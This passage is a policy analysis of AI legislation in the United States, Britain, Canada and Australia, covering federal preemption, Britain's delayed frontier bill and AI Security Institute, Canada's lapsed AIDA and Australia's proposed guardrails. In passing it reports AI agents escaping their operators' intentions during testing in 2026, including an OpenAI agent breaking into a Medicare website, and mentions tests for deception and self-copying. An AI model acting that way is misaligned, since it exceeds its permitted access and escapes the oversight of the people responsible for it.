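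A better argument for federal control than compliance costs is that a pandemic or a large cyberattack would cross state lines at once. Federal agencies have the classified information needed to judge such threats and can talk to other governments, while a state emergency office has neither advantage. It also seems a little odd for California's legislature to set safety policy for people in Ohio, who can't vote in its elections. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, told the same panel that Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

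### The argument for state authority

Federal competence helps only if the federal government uses it. Brad Carson of ARI called state lawmakers a "backstop" for the two decades in which Congress had stalled on technology, and Congress's record on frontier AI since 2023 does not refute him. Fiefia made the more familiar argument that states are "laboratories of democracy", whose experiments Congress can copy. The June draft is a decent example, since its sponsors apparently took much of the frontier section from the states.

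State laws also provide a safeguard if a federal law goes unenforced. If an Under Secretary kept the FRONTIER Act's verification duty from taking effect by licensing no one, the July text would still bar states from adopting their own verification rules, though they could sue under some of the other federal duties. If the Act set only a minimum standard, states such as New York or Illinois could adopt those rules.

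Fiefia objected to the freeze in the June draft because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Section 9 has no end date, so by his reasoning it is worse, though its subject is much narrower.

Alan Butler, EPIC's executive director, argued at the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave the rest to ordinary conflict preemption, under which federal law prevails when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the federal one. That would resolve contradictions, such as Schruers's example if one of the two laws were federal, but it would not give the industry uniform rules, because laws can differ without contradicting each other. For example, a company can meet both a 24-hour and a 72-hour deadline by reporting within 24 hours.

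For catastrophic risk, the states seem to have the better case at present, mainly because no federal system is operating yet. Bullock (2026) took a similar view of the June draft in *Congress Should Do Something*. He thought it was the best federal frontier framework anyone had proposed, but worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law. If a federal system were running with money and staff, the argument for a single rule on incident reports would be fairly strong.

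### Why preemption kept returning and kept failing

The industry has good reason to keep asking Congress for preemption, because fighting state bills one at a time is slow and companies often lose. CCIA opposed SB 5, a broad AI law in Connecticut, at a hearing in March 2026 and in May asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. One federal clause could override many such laws, so it becomes more valuable to companies with each law a state passes. Legislators who want safety rules also have a reason to keep preemption under discussion, because it is the main thing they can offer companies and Republicans in exchange for those rules.

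In 2025, supporters of overriding state AI laws offered almost nothing in return, which united opponents who agree on little else, including Democrats and Republicans who wanted to protect children and artists. Public opinion didn't help the supporters either. In an Annenberg survey from early 2026 that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI.

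In 2026 supporters of preemption offered concessions in return for overriding state laws, but had trouble agreeing on the terms. Marsha Blackburn, who had blocked the moratorium, proposed her own preemption plan. A summary from her office describes safety protocols for large frontier developers and reports to the Department of Homeland Security, in exchange for preempting state rules on how those developers manage catastrophic risk. The plan also included the child safety and copyright protections she had wanted all along. Her change of position suggests that in 2025 she objected largely to the moratorium's terms rather than to preemption itself.

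Duball (2026) reports in *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* that Blackburn and Cruz took the package to Trump on 20 July and left without his final endorsement. The House had already advanced a different child safety package, which lacked Senate support partly because it left out a duty of care for online platforms. Tying preemption to child safety had won Blackburn's support, but it also drew the package into an old dispute between the House and Senate.

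Trahan and Obernolte's trade ran into a different problem, which is that companies will concede more for a clause that displaces more state law, but fewer Democrats will vote for it. The November revision moves far towards the Democrats by setting a federal minimum to which each state can still add its own rules, so Schruers's members may have little reason to support it. With Democrats about to control both chambers, National Law Review predicts that preemption by Congress will become far less likely.

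## The United Kingdom's promised bill on the most powerful models

Labour won a majority in the House of Commons in July 2024 after promising to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI models. Unlike the US Congress, the new government didn't need sixty senators or a president's signature to pass a law, and it had no state AI laws to override. But by early December 2026, ministers had not published even a draft bill. The institute that the bill would have established in law continued to test models without it.

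### From white paper to King's Speech

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out the original policy in a white paper in March 2023. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their own fields, and Parliament would pass no AI statute for the time being. The medicines regulator, for example, would oversee AI in medical devices. This approach is sensible for a product with one use, but it works less well for a general-purpose model because no regulator is clearly responsible for the model itself. The same model might help one customer with a tax return and another with a pathogen.

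The government partly accepted this in its February 2024 response to comments on the white paper. It said that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems might eventually need binding duties, but that it wanted to understand the risks better before legislating. In April Michelle Donelan (2024), the technology secretary, agreed with a House of Lords committee that large language models would bring changes comparable to the invention of the internet. She had not proposed a bill by the time Sunak called an election the following month.

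Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech on 17 July 2024, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for the session of Parliament, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*, a column from March 2026, described this line as almost imperceptible. The government's list of bills for the session did not include an AI bill. Nine days after the speech, ministers announced an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was about economic growth, according to UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024).

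### What the bill would have done

Developers had already agreed to some testing, in voluntary commitments negotiated with governments around two summits, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024. The leading American companies also began giving British officials early access to their models. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, said he would make these agreements legally binding. He also planned to turn the AI Safety Institute, then part of his department, into a separate public body established by statute.

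A duty to submit models would have stopped a developer from withdrawing when testing became inconvenient. Establishing the institute in statute would have made it harder for a later minister to close it or pressure its scientists.

Mediafax's *Marea Britanie amână reglementarea inteligenței artificiale și plănuiește o lege mai cuprinzătoare*, a Romanian report, describes the original proposal as a narrow bill requiring companies to submit their models to the institute. Ministers never published a text, so nobody knows what would have happened to a model that failed a test. Going by the descriptions, the bill would have resembled S. 2938, which would give officials information but no power to refuse a release.

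### Two years of postponements

| When | What ministers promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | To "seek to establish" legislation | No AI bill on the list for the session |
| Late 2024 | A draft bill by the end of the year | No draft |
| Mid-2025 | A "comprehensive" bill in the next session | No AI bill in the King's Speech of May 2026 |
| Autumn 2025 | A consultation | Nothing by March 2026 |
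| August 2026 | A law if voluntary testing proves inadequate | No bill by early December |

Ministers repeatedly delayed the bill and weakened their commitment to it. By 2026 they said only that they might introduce one if the existing arrangements failed.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025. In January 2026 she gave her first speech on AI in the job, *Liz Kendall’s speech at Bloomberg* (Kendall, 2026). She praised Britain's "pragmatic approach on regulation" and said the country did not hold business back with unnecessary red tape.

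The King's Speech of May 2026 announced 37 bills, according to LabourList's *King’s Speech* (2026), but Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) noted that a dedicated AI bill was "conspicuous in its absence". The Regulating for Growth Bill did cover AI. It would let companies try out new products in "sandboxes", real settings where officials relax some rules. Kendall confirmed in June, in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (Kendall, 2026), that the bill would also provide for an "AI Growth Lab" covering the whole economy. These measures would make it easier to test new products, but would not make testing dangerous models compulsory.

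### A cyber bill instead

By September 2026 Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, now attended cabinet. Escapes by AI agents that summer had made his job much more prominent. On 7 September he told MPs, in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's institute had all reported agents that went beyond what their operators intended.

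His update contained no frontier AI bill. It listed £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. It also pointed to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in Parliament. Narayan argued that existing good security practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He may be right, but two of the world's leading developers and a government body with expert staff had all failed to follow that good practice voluntarily, so his point is a better argument for a law than against one.

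Ministers have since made the cyber bill their main legislative response. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as hospitals and water companies, extend them to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 12 October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the bill could also deal with loss of control and "near misses" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

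In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, criticised the announcement for including "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She also suspected that any reporting duty would fall on the victims of an incident. If an agent escaped from a developer's test and broke into a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report the attack, but the developer, which has the logs of what the agent did and where else it went, might not. A near miss, in which the agent escapes but harms nobody, has no victim to report it, so a reporting rule for near misses is of little use unless it applies to developers.

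### The institute without a statute

The institute is the part of Britain's policy that has lasted. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, and Sunak's government made it permanent at the time of the Bletchley summit. Donelan described the summit to MPs in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Narayan calls the institute the first body of its kind in the world.

In February 2025 Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI. The American institute also changed its name that year, but the British change was smaller in practice because the institute's scientists had already worked mostly on dangerous capabilities. They still test for loss of control. In February 2026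 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had run more than 30 tests in a couple of months against "clear red lines", including deception and a model's ability to copy itself (Hansard, 2026).

The institute now has over 100 technical specialists. Its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times the American center's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Neither body has its own statute, so political support is a better explanation for the difference than the law. A Conservative government created the institute, Labour kept it, and no party has campaigned to abolish it. The autumn Budget of 2026 added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the government hasn't said how much of that the institute will get.

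Funding for testers doesn't guarantee them access to models. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that ministers said in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. The Trump administration then blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing the latest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reported that the White House reversed the ban after Narayan lobbied against it. Narayan told Parliament that Britain had worked with the companies and the US government to "retain" access, and that the institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

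Kyle's bill probably would not have prevented this. A British law could fine a company for withholding a model or stop it from selling that model in Britain. But if the US government forbade an American company to share the model, the company would have to break one country's rules, and it would almost certainly obey its own government. The duty would have been more useful against a company that had lost interest in cooperating.

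The bill would also have done little about the summer's escapes, since all of them happened during testing or development. One involved the institute itself, which had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published the results. The institute responded well, and the American center, which has stopped publishing its research, could learn from it. But the institute was not required to publish, and a future minister could tell it not to.

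### Parliament's own attempts

Backbenchers and committees had been asking for a law since before Labour took office. In August 2023 the Commons science committee, partway through an inquiry into AI governance, urged Sunak to put a tightly focused AI bill in that November's King's Speech, but he did not. In its final report in May 2024, the committee was more cautious, asking the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments proved insufficient. The committee was also concerned by suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, and wanted ministers to name any that refused. In September 2026 it was still asking Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

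Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023 as a private member's bill, the kind a legislator brings without ministers' backing. It would have created an AI Authority to coordinate existing regulators and find gaps between them, and required businesses that develop or use AI to appoint an officer responsible for it. The Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but it lapsed that month when Parliament closed for the election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025. It lapsed again when the session ended in spring 2026, because private members' bills can't carry over to the next session.

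His bill was mainly about coordination across the whole economy and set no special tests for frontier models. It and Kyle's narrow bill would have filled each other's gaps.

Members also continued to raise the subject in debates. Peers discussed a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Hansard, 2026). In December 2025, MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where they could not vote on the topic (Hansard, 2025).

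Three proposals followed in the autumn of 2026. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented a private member's bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers a system that can seriously damage national security through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. This avoids the problem Sanders and Casar had with comparing a system to human performance, but a court might have to decide whether a hacking agent that could shut down a ministry's computers already qualifies. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government declined to back the bill but was "exploring" narrower action. The government also rejected a legal "kill switch", according to Mondaq's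 *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A single regulator would settle who is responsible for overseeing general-purpose models. But it would also have to deal with issues ranging from facial recognition to loss of control, which need different expertise, and it might give frontier AI only a small share of its attention.

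The most useful proposal came in November from the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises the report. The committee found ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, including:

- no legal power to get access to models;
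- no duty to report incidents and near misses;
- too little control over training, testing and internal use;
- too little protection for whistleblowers.

A new regulator could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already on the market. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, and the institute would supply the evidence. The committee wanted the regulator to be separate from the institute. That seems right, because developers will probably talk more openly to scientists who can't punish them. The separation is limited, though, because the regulator would act on what those scientists found.

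This goes far beyond what Kyle had planned, so the two-year delay has made the proposed law stronger, at least as written. Controls during development might have caught the July escapes, which a test before release would have missed.

### Why no bill came

The best-supported explanation for the delay in 2025 is American policy. Mediafax reports that ministers postponed the narrow bill to stay in line with the Trump administration and avoid discouraging investment. In the law firm Lewis Silkin's *AI Report Card Update!*, Davé (2026) also suspects a "Washington effect", in which American caution about regulation makes other governments cautious too. American policy doesn't explain everything, though. Ministers missed their first deadline, the end of 2024, three weeks before Trump took office, although they knew by then that he had won the election.

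Growth policy also worked against the bill. The government accepted 50 recommendations for its action plan, and Davé points out that stronger AI legislation was not among the commitments. But the narrow bill would have cost British start-ups nothing, since it would have applied to a handful of mostly American companies that had already agreed to testing. The economic case against it makes sense only if ministers feared that those companies would invest elsewhere.

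The copyright dispute accounts for some of the delay in 2025 but not much of it afterwards. Musicians including Elton John and Paul McCartney were fighting a plan to let developers train models on protected work unless the owner opted out. Kyle responded by putting copyright into the wider bill, which tied a fairly uncontroversial safety measure to one of the angriest arguments in Parliament. A 2025 act then required the government to report on the subject, and Kendall (2026) published the report on 18 March. The dispute continued, but ministers no longer had a report to wait for, and the King's Speech two months later still had no AI bill.

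Changes of minister probably mattered too, because Kendall inherited no bill to withdraw and could simply talk about other things. Turnover explains less after September 2025, because Narayan has held the AI brief since then.

Ministers give other reasons. In February Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that "the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". That may well be true, but Labour's promise was about the most powerful models, which are a small minority. In August he gave a better answer. He told Reuters that the government would consider a law if voluntary arrangements stopped protecting the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. That was a reasonable position, since the institute then had access to almost every major Western model. But he didn't say what would count as failure, and the White House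 soon showed how easily the access could stop.

By October, indecision seems to have been as much of an obstacle as policy. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes that Mediafax cites, 88% of Britons wanted the government to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed serious risks, so public opinion wasn't holding ministers back.

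Narayan offered a historical defence in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He said early laws against child labour achieved little until the state created a factory inspectorate in 1833, so institutions with expertise matter more than new laws alone. The example is good but doesn't help him much, because Parliament created those inspectors by statute and gave them the right to enter mills, while the institute's scientists have to be invited.

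### Burnham's compact

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was at a "tipping point". He read from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he had asked the institute to publish. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, the institute's directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to control them.

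Burnham's main response was diplomatic. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control over AI, openness about risks with quick reporting of incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping the technology out of the wrong hands. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass the cyber bill, but he did not announce a frontier AI bill.

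The G20 works by consensus, and Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, so any agreement the United States signs will probably be mild. Parliament could require incident reports and independent checks from companies operating in Britain without waiting for other countries. The business committee had already warned ministers not to let the search for an international agreement delay safeguards at home. Labour's original bill looks abandoned, in the sense used for the other cases, though no minister has said so.

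## Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada's government went further than Britain's and introduced a bill containing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The House of Commons approved the bill in principle, but it lapsed when the session of Parliament ended in January 2025, while a committee was still studying it. The Liberal Party then won another election and chose not to reintroduce the Act.

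### The bill as tabled

François-Philippe Champagne, the innovation minister, tabled Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. Two of its three acts would have rewritten the privacy rules for businesses and created a tribunal to hear appeals. The third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). IAPP (2022), an association of privacy professionals, described C-27 as essentially a new version of a privacy bill from the previous Parliament, with the AI act added.

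AIDA put most of its duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems. According to the Library of Parliament's *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27*, such a company would have had to:

- assess and reduce the risks of harm and of biased output;
- monitor whether its safeguards worked;
- keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system;
- notify the minister if the system caused, or was likely to cause, "material harm".

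The bill did not define a high-impact system. The cabinet would have set the criteria later by regulation, along with the meaning of "material harm", and would have chosen the date the act took effect. Elizabeth May of the Green Party asked, "When will we know what the bill means?" in a speech reproduced on openparliament.ca. Statutes usually leave detail to regulations, but companies could not tell from AIDA whether the law applied to them, which was what they most needed to know.

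The minister would have enforced the act with support from a new AI and Data Commissioner, according to Blakes' *Federal government proposes new law*. A court could have fined a company that neglected these duties up to $10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever was higher. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in revenue would have been $600 million. A single violation of the FRONTIER Act would reach that amount after 600 days at the usual maximum of $1 million a day.

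AIDA also included offences that applied whether or not a system was labelled high-impact. openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022) lists using illegally obtained personal information to build an AI system, and making a system available if its use causes serious harm. The maximum fine would have been $25 million or 5% of global revenue, and individuals could have gone to prison for up to five years less a day.

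### Champagne's amendments

ChatGPT soon made the bill look incomplete, because a general-purpose chatbot has no single use by which to classify it. Champagne told the House industry committee on 26 September 2023 that the government would consider amendments, but he did not provide their text. Two days later, opposition members stopped a hearing just after the privacy commissioner's opening remarks and demanded the amendments, as Tech Newsday's *Champagne squeezed to produce proposed amendments on privacy, AI bills* (2023) reported.

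Champagne sent the full text for AIDA on 28 November, with a guide from his ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. The guide and text (ISED, 2023) listed seven high-impact uses in place of the missing criteria: employment decisions, access to services, biometrics, online content moderation, health care and emergencies, courts, and policing. The cabinet would have had the power to change the list.

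Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend AIDA*, had already called an outline of this list vague and open-ended, and the full text largely supports his criticism. One item covers AI that decides "the type or cost of services to be provided to an individual", so a cinema that set ticket prices with AI would arguably have run a high-impact system. The ministry replied that compliance would take very little effort for low-risk uses.

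The amendments also added duties for general-purpose systems. The Logic's *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms* gave ChatGPT as an example of such a system.

### What a frontier developer would have had to do

The amendments set no compute threshold, so they covered every frontier developer that offered a system commercially in Canada, as well as many much smaller companies. The main duties depended on how far a system had got:

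| Stage | Duties for a general-purpose system |
|---|---|
| Research, training and testing | None |
| Before first release | Assess the harm that could come from any foreseeable use, add safeguards, test them, and have a qualified outsider check compliance |
| At release | Publish a description of the system's abilities, limits and risks |
| In operation | Keep people overseeing the system; if it causes serious harm or its safeguards fail, stop it, report to the commissioner and fix it before restarting |
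| After a major change | Treat the result as a new system |

The act would also have required a developer to have a written accountability framework and to make its best efforts to ensure that people could recognize the system's output as AI-generated. The minister could have ordered a company to withdraw a system whose use created a risk of "imminent and serious harm".

The duty to stop a system was surprisingly strict. If a developer had learned that users could reliably get past its chatbot's refusals and obtain instructions for making a pathogen, that would have counted as a failed safeguard even if nobody had been hurt, and the company would have had to take the chatbot offline until it had a better safeguard. Researchers regularly find ways around the safeguards of leading models, so on a literal reading most of those models would have gone offline repeatedly. The regulations would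 have needed to define how serious a safeguard's failure had to be to trigger the duty.

ISED wanted the same duty to cover near misses, nearly three years before British ministers took up the question.

AIDA would have done less about the incidents of summer 2026, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and the amendments did not apply to research and development. AIDA also defined harm as only injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. A pandemic would qualify, but a break-in at a company might not unless an individual was also harmed.

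Developers of open models might have avoided most of the duties. The amendments distinguished an AI system from a "machine learning model", and the rules for models applied only to those offered for use in a high-impact system. A developer that published only a model's weights could have argued that it had released a model rather than a general-purpose system.

The amendments also left much to later regulations. They listed nine requirements to meet before a general-purpose system's first release, and all but one, the duty to test the safeguards, depended at least partly on regulations that had not been written.

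### The committee's study

Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* (2022) lists 34 industry committee meetings on the bill, from 26 September 2023 to 26 September 2024. Besides calling AIDA vague, critics had three main complaints about it.

Critics complained that the government had consulted very little on AIDA before tabling it. Champagne replied by pointing to consultation after the bill was tabled. His October 2023 letter summarized consultations that had led to the amendments, according to Michael Walsh of the law firm Gowling WLG, and in his November letter he acknowledged extensive feedback received since June 2022. The feedback clearly improved the bill. But if the government had asked for it earlier, it might have had its list of high-impact uses ready when it tabled the bill instead of 17 months later.

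The second complaint was that Champagne's ministry had a conflict of interest, because it would police the industry while also being responsible for economic development. The amendments moved the power to investigate from the minister to the commissioner, who could have entered business premises, tested AI systems and ordered audits. If the minister requested an audit without reasonable grounds, the commissioner would have had to refuse and explain why in writing.

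That addressed only part of the complaint. The commissioner would still have worked inside the ministry, and only the minister could have ordered a company to fix or withdraw a system. The amendments also let the minister exercise the commissioner's powers if there was no commissioner, so a minister who found the commissioner inconvenient could have left the post empty.

Critics also objected to combining AI with privacy reform. May agreed with another member that C-27 was "three bills in one". The Speaker let members vote on AIDA separately at second reading in April 2023. The House approved the two portions by 205 to 109 and 203 to 112, but sent the bill to committee as a whole. In October 2023 the committee asked for the full text of the privacy amendments but agreed to wait for the AI amendments until it held hearings on AIDA.

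Champagne declined to split the bill and argued for passing it quickly. In his November letter, he warned that if Parliament failed to act, AI systems would "remain unregulated in Canada for many more years". He was right, but the government caused much of the delay. C-27 took ten months to pass second reading, and the committee first met on it five months later. The committee worked on it for a year, with long gaps, and then held no meetings on it for the last three months.

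### Why the bill stayed dead

On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. Prorogation ended the session while his party chose a successor, and C-27 lapsed. South Korea's National Assembly had managed to pass an AI law during its own political crisis the month before. But C-27 would probably have lapsed even without the crisis, because it still had to finish in committee, pass two more stages in the House and go through the whole Senate, with an election due by October.

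Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March and won the election in April. His government came from the same party, kept much of the same staff and had a finished set of amendments, so it could have reintroduced AIDA within weeks. Instead, Evan Solomon, whom Carney appointed as Canada's first AI minister, suggested moving away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" so that the economy could benefit (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI strategy coming soon, Solomon says*).

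This is the clearest explanation the government has given, and its later choices fit it well. On 15 June 2026 Solomon introduced Bill C-36, which AI Safety Gov Tracker's *Bill C-36* describes as the successor to C-27's privacy reforms. The government revived the parts of C-27 that it still wanted and left out AIDA. AIDA therefore counts as lapsed in January 2025 and abandoned after that.

### Strategy, chatbots and money

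Solomon began with a national AI strategy. The government held a 30-day "sprint" in autumn 2025, with a 28-member task force and more than 11,000 public submissions, according to ISED. The government used AI to sort the submissions. Critics thought the task force relied too much on the technology industry. Solomon had promised the strategy by the end of 2025, but it came out in June 2026 as *AI for All*, with an initial $2.7 billion.

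The main bill on AI since then is C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026. It would give social media platforms and the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly. The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026) reports that companies would have to lower the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who founded Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, called the bill an important first step but said its effect depended on how the details were worked out.

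C-34 covers many of the same companies as AIDA but a different kind of danger. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026) reported that witnesses at a committee hearing on 19 November talked about bullying, sexual extortion and chatbots that had explained how to take an overdose. A law can address these serious harms without settling any argument about superintelligence. But rules on what a chatbot tells its users would do almost nothing about an agent that breaks into computers.

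The government seems to have learned from C-27's problems. It put chatbots and privacy in separate bills, and C-36 would create a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission instead of a commissioner inside the ministry. C-34 was still in a House committee in late November, and C-36 had not begun second reading by August, according to the Parliament of Canada (2026).

Solomon has talked more about frontier risk since the escapes by AI agents. In September, Carney and other leaders discussed a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When a reporter asked whether Canada was leading that effort, Solomon pointed to the chatbot rules and to $150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety*). In November, he described Canadians' safety as the top priority and gave children, privacy and data as examples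 (Jäger, 2026, *Minister shares concerns about ‘frontier of AI’*).

The $150 million goes to LawZero, a Montreal organization, and Germany is adding €100 million. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) lists the Canadian funding among the measures in the November budget, along with plans for 500 megawatts of computing capacity and a stake of up to $1.6 billion in the Canadian AI company Cohere. The research may produce safer methods, but no Canadian law would require a developer to use them.

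### An institute that outlived the bill

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, eight weeks before C-27 lapsed. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, puts the institute's funding at $50 million over five years. Decoder.ca's *Canada Launches AI Safety Institute to Assess Risks* (2024) reported that the institute would test models and support outside researchers through CIFAR, a research organization.

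The institute needed a budget and a minister's decision, not a statute, so the end of the session didn't affect it. It also survived the change of prime minister and the election. Its stated purpose still covers frontier risk, including systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight", according to its *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* page. It has been easier to keep than AIDA partly because it requires nothing of companies without their agreement.

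That is also its main weakness, as it is for the American and British institutes. The Canadian institute has an agreement with Cohere on safety research and testing, and the government plans to own part of Cohere. The institute also sits in the same ministry that would have housed AIDA's commissioner, so a version of the old objection to that regulator applies here. The conflict of interest is smaller because the institute can't punish anyone, but a bad test result could still reduce the value of the government's investment.

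The institute is also small. Its funding averages $10 million a year, and the planned stake in Cohere could be worth 32 times the institute's five-year budget. A later government could close the institute by not renewing its funding.

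## Australia's consultation on mandatory guardrails

Australia's Labor government, like Canada's Liberals, won an election in 2025 and then dropped the AI rules it had been preparing. It had consulted the public twice and published a list of ten duties for companies, but never written a bill. In July 2026 it announced mandatory AI standards. Two months later it learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website, and decided to add safety duties for frontier developers.

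### From discussion paper to proposals

Ed Husic, the industry and science minister, opened the first consultation on 1 June 2023 with a discussion paper. According to Sidley's *Australian Government Commences Public Consultation on National Regulatory Framework* (2023), the government wanted to find gaps in its laws and encourage more Australians to use AI. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australian Government's interim response* records over 500 submissions in nine weeks, more than a fifth of them from individuals.

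The government published its interim response on 17 January 2024. According to Mallesons' *Australian Government Interim Response on the regulation of AI*, the government concluded that existing laws did not adequately address the risks of AI and that it would regulate instead of relying only on voluntary commitments. It had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws or write a new one. A temporary group of experts in law, ethics and technology led the work on the details, according to ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI* (2024).

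Husic released the resulting proposals on 5 September 2024. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) pointed out that Australia had few rules for AI developers, although it regulated developers of gene and nuclear technology. The department wanted duties that would prevent harm before anyone used a system. These duties would apply to AI in "high-risk settings". It asked how to define those settings and how to cover general-purpose models, which have no single setting.

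The ten guardrails included testing, human oversight and a right to challenge decisions, as Abbott (2024), in *Australia Proposes Mandatory Guardrails for AI*, reported. In plain words, organizations would have to:

1. publish who is accountable for their AI and how they will comply with the rules;
2. identify risks and reduce them;
3. protect their systems and check the quality and origin of their data;
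4. test models and monitor them in use;
5. make sure people can oversee a system and intervene;
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI, its decisions or its output;
7. give affected people a way to challenge what a system does;
8. share information with other companies in the supply chain so that they can manage risks too;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. undergo an assessment that certifies their compliance.

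The government released a voluntary standard the same day that closely matched the proposed mandatory guardrails, according to Corrs' *Australia releases proposed mandatory guardrails for AI regulation*. Companies could therefore start adopting similar measures before any law required them to.

The ten proposed guardrails suited hiring software better than frontier models. Being able to challenge a decision would help a rejected job applicant, for example, but not the victim of a cyberattack. The guardrails on risk management and testing would have been useful for frontier models, but none of the ten would have let the government block a release or required companies to report incidents to it.

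### Three ways to make them law

The department set out three legal options. Under the first, Parliament would put the guardrails into existing laws, one field at a time, so that the medicines regulator would apply them to medical AI and the financial regulators to banking. This would use regulators' existing expertise but, like Britain's 2023 white paper, would leave nobody clearly responsible for general-purpose models.

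Under the second option, Parliament would pass a framework law and amend existing laws to match. The framework could define "high-risk" and the guardrails once, so regulators wouldn't each write their own definitions. But regulators would still work through existing laws, and any gaps between those laws might remain.

The third option was a single AI act for the whole economy. It suited frontier models best, because it could place duties directly on a developer regardless of how customers used the model. It would also have overlapped the most with existing regulators.

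### What the submissions said

The second consultation lasted only four weeks. *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October 2024. The government does not seem to have published a count of supporters and opponents.

Replies to the proposal paper varied. The Law Council of Australia, the country's main body for lawyers, called it "thoughtfully prepared" in *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024). The AIIA, which represents the technology industry, supported clear, risk-based rules in its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) but wanted them to stay flexible. The Reserve Bank of Australia, the central bank, made no recommendations in its *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* but was unsure what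 counted as high-risk or general-purpose AI.

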